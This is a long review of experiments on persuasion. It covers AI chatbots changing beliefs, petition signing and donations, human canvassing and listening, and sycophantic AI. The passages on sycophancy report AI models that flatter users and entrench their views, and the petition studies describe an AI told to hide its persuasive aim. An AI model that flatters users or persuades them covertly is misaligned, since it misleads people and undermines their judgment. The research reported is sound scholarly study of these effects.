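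The No Facts version also helps test for demand effects, although Costello and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. Participants read the same introduction as in the standard version, and the AI told them just as plainly that their theory was wrong, so they had the same hint about which answer would please. If obliging behaviour explained most of the 10.9 points, a similar fall should have appeared here. The exception would be people who feel obliged to give way only after hearing a good argument, but they are already quite close to being persuaded.

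Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. The researchers had another model rate the AI's first messages, and No Facts conversations scored about the same as standard ones for building rapport and finding common ground. In another version, the researchers told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them. Rapport was much lower, but belief still fell by 11.6 points. A friendly manner was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect. However, these ratings describe what the AI wrote, and participants may have experienced the conversations differently.

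The name "No Facts" is loose, because the instruction took away sources, precise claims and logical argument all at once. The experiment therefore can't show which ones people needed.

The second experiment also tested whether people needed a conversation. Some participants read a single AI-written message that responded to their own reasons, and they couldn't reply. The message had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. This roughly matches the results in *Levers*, where GPT-4o's conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than its messages, so the messages had about 71 percent of the conversations' effect. Much of a conversation's measured influence may come from what the AI tells people, and less from the exchange itself.

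### People who left before the second rating

In the second experiment, 18 of the 354 people who began the full conversation (5.1 percent) left without giving a final rating, compared with 0.8 percent of those who read the single message and 2.4 percent of the control group. Uneven dropout like this can distort a randomised comparison. If the 18 people left because the AI annoyed them and failed to change their minds, the average of those who stayed exaggerates its effect.

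Costello and colleagues accounted for the 26 people who left by assuming that their views had not changed. They copied each person's first rating into the space for the second and ran the analysis again. In the treatment group, averaging over all 354 people instead of the 336 who stayed reduces the fall from 14.6 points to 13.9. The same step reduces the control group's fall from 1.4 points to just under 1.4. The difference between the groups is 12.5 points, the same as in the full analysis.

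Assuming no change is cautious, but an annoyed person might have become more convinced of the theory. Even that couldn't have changed the conclusion here. Everyone started at 50 or above, so nobody could have risen by more than 50 points. If all 18 had risen by that much, average belief in the treated group would still have fallen by about 11 points.

In the gun-law experiment, most people who left a chat early still answered the final survey, so the researchers could use their real answers. When people leave the study altogether, researchers have to make assumptions about what they would have answered.

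### From views to signatures

All of this evidence consists of ratings people gave on a slider. Costello and colleagues reported that the conversations in the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories also shifted what people intended to do, but people often don't do what they intend to. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues argue that if the fear is that AI will influence behaviour, researchers should measure behaviour.

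Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, had 14,779 British participants, some of whom took part in both. Participants discussed one of eight real petitions with an AI for about seven minutes. The causes included nuclear disarmament, protecting trees, proportional representation and a ban on facial recognition. The researchers told the AI to get the person to sign without revealing this aim.

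Participants were more likely to sign a petition than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that these effects were comparable with, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the campaigns differed a great deal.

The conversations had less effect on other actions. In the first experiment, people who had talked about the petition gave the organisation behind it about 8 pence more than the control group did, from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. They made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. "Behaviour"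 includes actions that take very different amounts of effort or money, so an AI that is good at getting people to sign a petition may be much less good at getting them to work for the cause.

Signatures also have weaknesses as a measure. The participants were paid to sit through the conversation, whereas most people who meet a campaigning chatbot in daily life can close the window. Signatures are still subject to demand effects, since someone may sign because the AI has just spent seven minutes asking them to, much as people sign a petition in the street to get past the canvasser. Requiring a name and email address makes this less likely, because giving them has a small but lasting downside.

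### Does moving opinion predict moving people to act?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also measured support for each petition, so they could test whether the versions of the AI that changed opinion most were the ones that gained the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three types of instruction. The researchers estimated each version's effect on support and on signing, then calculated the correlation between the two effects across versions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, which tested eight persuasion strategies.

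They conclude that effects on attitudes may be a poor guide to effects on behaviour. The correlations alone are weak support for this, because they come from 15 pairs of numbers and 8 pairs, however many thousands of people stand behind each pair. A standard approximation for the 95 percent interval around a correlation r from n pairs is

tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)).

This gives an interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two results still leaves an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data therefore don't exclude a correlation of 0.5, which would make attitude effects quite useful for predicting signatures, or a moderately negative correlation. The researchers accurately write in their summary, "We observed no evidence of a correlation", but the heading in their paper that calls the two "uncorrelated" is too strong.

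The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, as the researchers themselves point out. In the second experiment, the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest by 23.7, while effects on support ranged from almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25. If nearly every strategy gains about the same number of signatures, no other measure can do much to predict which strategies gain more.

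Random error makes the problem worse, because error in either list pulls a correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, each strategy had roughly 1,000 participants, and a statistical test showed that the differences in signing were larger than chance alone would produce. The result implies that around two thirds of the variation between strategies was real. In the first experiment, each of the 15 versions had only about 430 people, so each version's signing rate could easily be off by 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction, which may be more than the real differences between versions.

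A correlation between versions of an AI also doesn't show how opinion and action are related in individuals. People whose support for a petition rose might have been far more likely to sign it, even if the correlation between versions was zero. The researchers tested the narrower but useful question of whether a campaign or a safety team could rank persuasion methods by their effect on opinion and expect the same ranking for action.

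### Stronger evidence for a gap

Two comparisons in the same data support the researchers' conclusion better than the correlations do. The first is between the instruction to supply facts about the issue, which changed opinions most in the *Levers* experiments, and the other seven strategies. In the second petition experiment, supplying facts was again among the most effective strategies for raising support, but it had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the others. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and it included about 1,000 people in the facts group and 7,000 in the other groups. The second comparison uses people's own reports of how much they had learned, which rose with effects on support but not with effects on signing.

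The first experiment only partly confirms this. The factual instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mixture of other instructions, but the two were about as effective as each other at producing signatures, raising signing by 12 and 13 points respectively.

Some strategies in the second experiment had no statistically significant effect on support for the petition, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A researcher who measured only attitudes would have called some of these conversations failures. This comparison doesn't depend on ranking the strategies or on a correlation from eight data points.

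The strategies suggest how it could happen. In one, the AI led people through a series of small commitments, from agreeing with a general value to saying that they would act on it. In another, it helped them plan exactly when and how they would sign. Both methods can work without changing what anyone thinks of nuclear weapons or pig farming, so a signature is poor evidence that a belief has changed. An experiment that recorded only signatures would detect the AI's influence, but researchers could still draw the wrong conclusion about its effect on people's views.

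### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes what people want, and mobilisation, which gets them to act on what they already want. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues think this distinction explains their results. When they separated participants by the views they held before the conversation, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who hadn't already supported the petition, and the effects on signing among those who had.

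An attitude scale and a count of petition signatures can each miss a change that the other records. Suppose two people talk with an AI about the petition to protect trees. One already gives it the highest possible support, so her score can't rise, but she has never got round to signing anything, and now she does. The other thinks the country needs houses more than trees. The AI persuades him that the two can coexist, and his support rises from 2 to 4 out of 7, but he still doesn't want to sign.

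The pattern could also be an artefact, since people at the top of a scale, like the woodland lover, have no room to move up it. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't account for the difference. However, the analysis was exploratory, meaning that they hadn't committed to it before seeing the data, and it needs repeating.

If the pattern holds, a government concerned that a foreign campaign might turn its citizens against an alliance would need to measure attitudes, especially among people who currently favour the alliance. A party concerned about its rivals' turnout would learn little from measuring attitudes, because its rivals' voters may already hold the views the AI promotes and only need to be persuaded to vote. However, these experiments did not test voting, which takes far more effort than signing a petition online.

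### Real money for Save the Children

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured a different action, donating to charity. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A control group talked about something else. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to keep and how much to give to the charity.

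The researchers told the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves instead of using the instruction that had worked best on opinions. They had found in the petition experiments that facts about an issue were a poor way to get people to act. On average, people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, compared with 6.6 pence more for people who talked with a canvasser.

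In a separate experiment on political opinions, canvassers from a British fundraising firm had moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI had moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The AI therefore had a larger effect than the canvassers on both opinions and giving. In the petition experiments, by contrast, success at changing opinions didn't reliably lead to more signatures. One explanation is that the AI and the canvassers differed so much that almost any measure would have ranked them the same way, while the eight petition strategies were too similar to be ranked so consistently. The two canvasser experiments also used different instructions and subjects, so they don't show that a bigger effect on opinion leads to a bigger effect on giving.

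About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's effect on opinions was still detectable after a longer gap, but only 14 percent of it remained. If the effect on giving had faded to the same degree, about 3 pence of the original 21.3 would have been left. The follow-up would probably have missed an effect that small, because the control group had only 341 people to begin with and even the first estimate had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence. These results therefore don't show that attitudes last longer than generosity.

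## Whether better conversations between people change more minds

Many canvassers learn to listen before they argue, on the theory that people are easier to persuade once they feel heard. If that theory is right, even researchers who care only about influence could use people's ratings of a conversation, because the conversations people liked best would also be the ones that changed their views. The best tests of the theory come from conversations between two people, most of them without AI.

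*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) traces the belief that better conversations change more minds to psychological theories about self-image. According to these theories, giving way in an argument means admitting a mistake and can leave people feeling manipulated, so they protect themselves by thinking of objections or ignoring what they hear. People should feel less threatened by someone who asks for their opinion and doesn't criticise it, and so find it easier to concede a point. Psychologists have found some support for this, mostly in laboratory studies.

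### Separating the story from the listening

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the belief that listening well makes people more persuasive. American participants had 1,485 video conversations about unauthorised immigration, each about ten minutes long, with professional canvassers working for the researchers. They discussed whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, according to *Being a 'good listener' won't help you change another person's mind* (2025), a news report on the experiment.

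For each conversation, the researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. They also decided, randomly and independently, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality listening, which meant taking an interest in the participant's opinions without judging them. This two-by-two design produced conversations with both the story and the listening, only the story, only the listening, or neither.

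A hypothetical example shows why they needed all four. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 out of 100 after a conversation with neither ingredient and 54 after a conversation with both. Several things could explain the four-point difference.

| Explanation | Neither | Listening only | Story only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the story matters | 50 | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Only listening matters | 50 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
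| Each adds 2 points | 50 | 52 | 52 | 54 |
| The story works only on people who feel heard | 50 | 50 | 50 | 54 |

A researcher who compared only "neither" with "both" would find a 4-point effect in every row and couldn't tell the explanations apart. With all four groups, she can also calculate how much more persuasive listening makes the story:

boost from listening = (both − listening only) − (story only − neither).

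The first bracket is the story's effect on people who were listened to well, and the second is its effect on people who weren't. The boost is 4 points in the bottom row and zero in the other three rows.

A story told by a canvasser reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants and changed policy attitudes, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. The story was just as effective when the canvasser hadn't practised high-quality listening. Listening without a story didn't significantly change opinions, according to *Being a 'good listener' won't help you change another person's mind*.

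Participants still thought better of the canvassers who listened well and processed what they heard more thoroughly, which makes it less likely that bad listening explains the null result. Psychologists had expected both effects to make people easier to persuade. Perhaps they don't because a participant who thinks harder about a story may also think of more objections to it, and one who likes the canvasser still has no new reason to change their mind about college fees.

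Santoro and colleagues couldn't find that the canvassers' listening changed participants' opinions, but someone judging by what participants thought of the canvassers would have concluded that it did.

### How much the listening result rules out

An experiment of this size could still have missed a modest boost. If the four groups were equal, each had about 371 people, and the 95 percent margin of error on the boost was roughly 1.96 × √(4/371), or 0.20 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin to about 0.12 if those answers correlated at 0.8 with their later ones. The margin for the story's average effect is half as wide because that estimate compares two halves of the sample, while the boost is the difference between two comparisons, each using half the sample.

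The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a story persuades only people who feel heard. It is weaker evidence against a small benefit from feeling heard, and canvassing usually has small effects.

The news report describes the canvassers as neutral and disengaged when they weren't listening well. If so, the experiment compared attentive canvassers with indifferent ones, and no participant had to talk to a hostile one. The theory about self-image is mainly about the threat of being judged, and an indifferent canvasser poses little of that threat. A canvasser who openly disapproved of the participant might well keep a good story from persuading them, but the researchers didn't test that.

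### What the doorstep experiments could not separate

Earlier results had seemed more favourable to listening. Kalla and Broockman ran three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. The canvassers used the core technique of deep canvassing, which the researchers call the non-judgmental exchange of narratives. They asked for a voter's opinion, listened without criticising it, and told relevant personal stories or drew them out of the voter.

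In the first experiment, canvassers went to voters' homes to talk about unauthorised immigrants. Some voters heard only arguments, which had no detectable effect on their prejudice or policy attitudes. Others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. Their attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be an average shift of 2 points.

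The other two experiments were about transgender people, and the effects were 0.08 standard deviations and, for conversations by phone, 0.04. These changes are small, but the canvassers arrived or called unannounced to discuss subjects on which people tend to have strong views, and most earlier attempts to reduce such prejudice had either required months of effort or produced effects that wore off within days.

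Both kinds of doorstep conversation used the same arguments, so the arguments can't explain why only one kind worked. But the canvassers added the stories and the non-judgmental listening together, so the experiment had only the "neither" and "both" columns of the invented table. Some voters also told stories of their own, which is another possible cause. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate a particular mechanism.

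The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The story could also have caused most of the persuasion on the doorstep, with some of the effect wrongly attributed to listening. Kalla and Broockman were both on the team that later tested listening separately, and Kalla has since told The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, that the canvasser's own story is the most important one and that what matters is that "it's a really good story". According to the same article, the two researchers have found one subject, abortion, on which deep canvassing had no effect.

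Stories may persuade people when arguments don't because they are harder to rebut and less likely to seem manipulative. Kalla and Broockman give the example of a canvasser who points out that immigrants are only a small share of the population. A voter can answer that immigrants will still compete for jobs, but has no equally quick answer to a story about what happened to one person.

By contrast, *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (2025) reports that people's attitudes changed after they were trained in how to listen. However, the researchers say their design could only partly establish cause, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned listening at random.

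### Stories, facts and AI canvassers

The doorstep results are hard to reconcile with the *Levers* experiments, in which facts worked best and deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. One possible reason is that a language model can produce far more relevant facts in a few minutes than a canvasser can. Another is that the *Levers* participants discussed hundreds of political issues, and may have had weaker opinions on many of them than American voters have on immigrants or transgender people.

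An experiment on AI-led deep canvassing suggests that a conversation's effect depends at least partly on its subject. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, 1,108 American adults talked with a language model about either immigration or, as a control, smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

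The researchers then looked for the parts of the conversations that were associated with the largest changes in attitude. The strongest predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the AI told a specific immigrant's story. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict attitude change.

The stories still seemed to matter more than the information when the persuader was an AI. But the researchers didn't assign these sequences at random. They could occur only with people who said they had no experience of immigration, and those people may have been easier to persuade whatever the AI told them. The sequence also begins with a question about the participant's life, so it combines the story with some of the listening.

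### Talking about a perfect day

Conversations between political opponents can also change how they feel about each other. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike of people who support the other party. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two people can want nearly the same tax rate and still detest each other's parties. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group.

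Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans they didn't know for video calls. In the first of two experiments, all 478 participants discussed what their perfect day would look like. Just before the call, the researchers told some pairs that they supported opposing parties. Participants in the control group also talked with someone from the other party, but weren't told so.

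Participants who knew they were talking to an opponent felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than the control group did, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that this would reverse more than two decades of growing dislike. Participants were also more inclined to think that the other party's voters respected their own side. They didn't feel warmer towards their own party, so a generally better mood can't explain the result.

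Both groups had a pleasant chat with a political opponent, and the researchers varied only whether people knew their partner was an opponent. The 9-degree difference therefore measures how people respond when they know that a likeable stranger belongs to the party they dislike. It doesn't show that a better conversation produces more warmth than a worse one.

When the researchers asked again about three months later, the effect had gone, with an estimate of −0.02 standard deviations. The improvement in how much respect people expected from the other side hadn't lasted either. Participants had gone back to the news, friends and relatives that had shaped their feelings, and the researchers had suggested this would wear the effect away.

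### Talking about disagreement

The second experiment had 338 participants and added two topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversation again made people warmer towards the other side, by 0.41 standard deviations. Neither political conversation had a statistically significant effect on warmth, and people who had talked about politics ended up significantly less warm than those who had talked about their perfect day.

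The topics differed in more than one way. Both political conversations drew attention to disagreement and also made people talk about their party loyalties. Santoro and Broockman think disagreement is the likelier cause, and they cite another experiment in which partisans who talked about politics while focusing on common ground did come to like each other more. But they can't rule out the talk of party loyalties with their own data.

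Among people who talked about parties, those who explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to than the control group, by 0.67 standard deviations. Those who criticised the other party talked longest, with a median of 17.9 minutes compared with about 13.5 in the other groups, and afterwards they thought it more important for the two sides to talk. In recordings of these conversations, the researchers often heard people agree with criticisms of their own party.

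The estimate is too imprecise to show whether criticising the other party increases warmth. It was 0.15 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.20, which implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.08 to 0.38. That range includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as that of the perfect-day conversation.

People who had discussed the other party's flaws also gave policy answers slightly closer to that party's positions, by 0.17 standard deviations. The result was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, some of which can look significant by chance. If a larger experiment confirmed it, that would mean a conversation with little measurable effect on warmth changed policy views more than the friendly one did.

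The warmer feelings also did not depend on a greater sense of being heard. In the second experiment, the researchers found no evidence that the perfect-day group felt more listened to than the control group or liked their conversation partners more, which makes sense because both groups had the same topic. Neither rating would therefore have revealed the change in how people felt about the other party.

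### Why warmth did not reach politics

Many people who organise conversations across party lines hope to foster friendliness and also strengthen what Santoro and Broockman call democratic accountability, meaning that voters judge politicians by their actions, not just their party. The researchers asked, for example, whether people would still vote for a candidate from their own party who had violated democratic norms, and whether they supported cooperation between the parties in the legislature.

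The first experiment included nine such outcomes, and the perfect-day conversation had no reliable effect on any of them. Participants didn't move towards the other party's policy views, and they weren't more open to discussing politics with its supporters, even after a pleasant conversation with one.

Santoro and Broockman had predicted this because they thought the effect would require several steps. A participant who warmed to Republican voters would also have to warm to Republican politicians before she might become less willing to vote on party lines. In both experiments, participants seem to have warmed only to the other party's voters. The first experiment showed a small rise in warmth towards the other party's politicians, but it wasn't significant after the same correction for the number of tests.

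These null results apply to a single short chat between untrained strangers. The margins of error on the main estimates were up to 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiments could have missed smaller effects. The participants were also unusually willing to talk. Of the 4,506 people invited to the first experiment, 986 entered the online waiting room and 478 managed to start a conversation. People unwilling to join a video call with a stranger may be the ones who dislike the other party most.

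### Better replies and unchanged opinions

Participants may not notice whether a discussion was constructive, so some researchers judge what people write. The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes an experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen, with 3,303 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In July and August 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 write counterarguments tailored to each participant's political beliefs. Three people graded the replies using a standard set of criteria.

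The counterarguments varied in whether they were respectful or sarcastic, relied on evidence or emotion, expressed willingness to compromise, and carried a party label. A respectful tone made a high-quality reply 9 percentage points more likely, evidence 6 points and willingness to compromise 5 points. The party label made little difference, though counterarguments without one did best. Counterarguments with all the favourable features raised the share of constructive replies from 24 to 47 percent.

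Core political views didn't shift, although participants became more open to other perspectives. The quality of the discussion nearly doubled by an outside standard, so generous ratings can't explain the result. This differs from the *Levers* experiments, in which a written message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points. Part of the reason may be that core views are broader than the single claim an argument addresses. An argument about an immigration proposal might change a reader's opinion of that proposal without changing their general politics.

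### Feelings about people and views on policy

These experiments suggest only that a warm or respectful conversation can change how people feel about each other without changing their views on policy. The perfect-day experiments produced the largest change in feelings, but they are weaker evidence about policy because the conversation gave participants no reason to reconsider their policy views. The listening experiment is better evidence because every conversation in it was about immigration. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser but had no detectable effect on their opinion of immigration policy.

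Feelings and policy views can also change together. The story about an undocumented immigrant reduced prejudice and shifted policy attitudes in the same conversation, and both also changed when canvassers exchanged stories with people at their doors. Whether policy views change seems to depend on whom people come to feel more warmly about. Sympathy for an immigrant is a reason to support a policy that would help immigrants, while liking the canvasser or learning that a Republican enjoys the same everyday things is not a reason to change one's view of a policy.

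The assistant in the gun-law experiment provided something close to this kind of listening but didn't add a story. Based on these findings, we would expect its partners to be happier but their views on gun policy to change little.

### Whether listening keeps people talking

People who value listening can reasonably reply that it may keep someone willing to hear a story at all. The participants in the listening experiment had agreed to a video conversation before it began, so the experiment measured how persuasive the story was among people already willing to talk. A canvasser who calls unannounced has to persuade people to give those ten minutes.

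Better listening could have a large benefit even if it never made a story more convincing, because more people might stay to hear it. Suppose a canvasser knocks on 100 doors, 20 people stay long enough to hear the story, and it moves each of them by 4 points. The average shift across all 100 households is 0.8 points. If better listening persuades 40 people to stay, and the story moves them just as much, the average doubles to 1.6 points.

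Some of the evidence makes this plausible. Participants thought better of canvassers who listened, which might make them more willing to talk again, and people in the Copenhagen experiment answered respectful arguments more constructively than sarcastic ones. The subject of a conversation may also affect whether people have it. In the second experiment by Santoro and Broockman, people assigned to discuss the other party's flaws were less likely to have the conversation than people in the control group, although the differences across all four groups could be due to chance.

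There is less evidence that feeling heard makes people stay in a conversation longer. The gun-law assistant made partners feel better understood, but assisted chats were no more likely than ordinary ones to reach their full length. In the video experiments, the longest conversations were those in which people told an opponent what was wrong with the opponent's party.

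## Whether the AI conversations people rate highly change more minds

Canvassers who listened well made a better impression on people but did not change more of their views. The link between ratings and influence matters even more for AI, because developers train their models partly to satisfy users. If the conversations people rate highly also change more minds, that training could make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. A company could then also monitor influence simply by checking its users' ratings.

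An AI can earn a good rating just by agreeing with people. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

### Flattery about a real quarrel

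In their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict of their own, such as a time when they had excluded someone. Each person discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the flattering version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

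Afterwards, participants rated the AI, how far they had been in the right, and how far they agreed with three statements about repairing the relationship, such as "I should apologize for what happened". In two further experiments, 1,605 people instead imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum and read a single reply. The forum's community had judged the writer of the dilemma to be in the wrong.

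The table shows scores with flattery minus scores with criticism. Trust is scored from 0 to 7, and the other outcomes from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Live chat | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.43 | +0.47 | +0.68 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.45 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
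| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.61 | +0.83 | +0.96 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 | +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 | −1.04 |

People rated flattering AI replies higher in every experiment, and those replies left them more sure of themselves. Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person in it. After a critical AI reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault in that message, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one.

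The experiments can't show whether people prefer the AI that influences them more, because they had no neutral comparison. In the live chat, people's average belief that they were in the right was roughly 5.2 with the flattering version and 4.2 with the critical one. If the average would have been 4.2 without any conversation, only the flattering version changed it, but if it would have been 5.2, only the critical version did, even though people liked that version less. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral adviser would not have solved the problem, but a control conversation about an unrelated subject could have.

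### Better ratings for the same words

The second experiment with imagined dilemmas is a more direct test. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written them. The flattering and critical replies were worded identically whether they were presented as written by an AI or by a person.

People who thought they were reading a human's advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher, trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more, and were more willing to return. But the researchers found no significant difference in how the advice affected people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends.

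A more trusted adviser should have moved flattered readers further up the scale and criticised readers further down, widening the gap between them. That gap was 1.55 points, and the experiment could have detected a large increase in it. But the published intervals suggest a margin of error of at least half a point on any change in the gap, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

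One rating, perceived objectivity, did correlate with influence. The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more flattery affected their sense of being right and their willingness to repair the relationship. But the researchers didn't assign perceived objectivity at random, so it's unclear whether people accept advice because it seems objective or call it objective because they agree with it.

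### What people enjoyed and what moved them

Three experiments with 3,285 participants come closer to separating the two. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people discussed divisive political issues with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after talking with GPT-4o. Some used the model without special instructions, and a control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats.

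The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants consistently preferred the flattering chatbots, so their preference helped predict which way their attitudes would shift. But preference would have been a poor test of whether a chatbot influenced people at all, because the disagreeable ones changed attitudes too.

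People also thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so a company that relied on users to report political bias would hear mostly about the chatbots that challenged users.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested flattering and disagreeable chatbots with and without facts. Some flattering chatbots gave facts supporting the participant's side, while others offered only validation. Some disagreeable chatbots used facts to argue against the participant, while others simply disagreed. The effect on how extreme and certain people's views were came mainly from one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from validation.

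People can enjoy talking to a chatbot that praises them without changing their opinions much. Similarly, in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, the No Facts version of the chatbot built about as much rapport as the standard version but changed beliefs far less. If a chatbot praises people and also gives them a one-sided set of facts, they may both enjoy the conversation and change their opinions. Enjoyment ratings alone won't show which kind of chatbot people used.

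### When more flattery meant lower ratings

Flattery doesn't always improve ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 standard tasks in economics and related fields, such as choosing investments or deciding how much money to give to someone else. Before each decision, participants reported which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary AI or one instructed to flatter them more, or decided without a chat.

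Talking to the ordinary AI narrowed the gap in final choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chat. The gap narrowed even though the AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning. If the AI had simply encouraged everyone's leanings, the gap should have grown, as 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study expected.

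With the more flattering version, that difference grew to 59 points. The narrowing effect was weaker, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the difference from the one among people who had no chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. In this study, people gave better ratings to the AI that moved them further from their first inclination. Rathje and colleagues found the opposite when they compared flattering chatbots with disagreeable ones.

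However, Conlon and Schwardmann made an already flattering AI more flattering, whereas Rathje and colleagues compared flattery with disagreement. People may enjoy some validation but tire of a chatbot that offers little else. The economic decisions also gave people a reason to want good advice. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Someone trying to choose the right investment may appreciate an AI that points out a mistake, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may be hoping for support.

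Participants also chose in advance which tasks they wanted AI help with. They tended to want it for tasks where they later found the AI more useful and enjoyable, but the researchers found no evidence that they wanted it more for tasks where it pushed people further towards their initial leaning.

### Warning people about flattery

If flattery persuades people partly because they rate the AI favourably, lowering those ratings should make it less persuasive. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with a flattering version of GPT-4o, in the same eight-round format as the earlier live chat.

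The researchers varied only a banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a basic notice that the chatbot was an AI, not a human. A third saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of the two warning banners in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

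| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | no significant effect | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | no significant effect | no significant effect |
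| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The basic notice had no detectable effect. The stronger labels lowered people's opinion of the AI, but the researchers did not detect any reduction in its influence. How much that rules out depends on the smallest effect they had decided would matter.

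These small numbers can be compared with results from the earlier live chat, which can also be converted to standard deviations because its confidence intervals imply how widely people's answers varied. Compared with criticism, flattery raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.27 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by about 0.64. The labels therefore undid well over half of the gain in trust. If trust were the main reason flattery worked, the labels should have undone a similar share of its effect on belief, or nearly 0.4, but the largest reduction within the intervals is 0.20.

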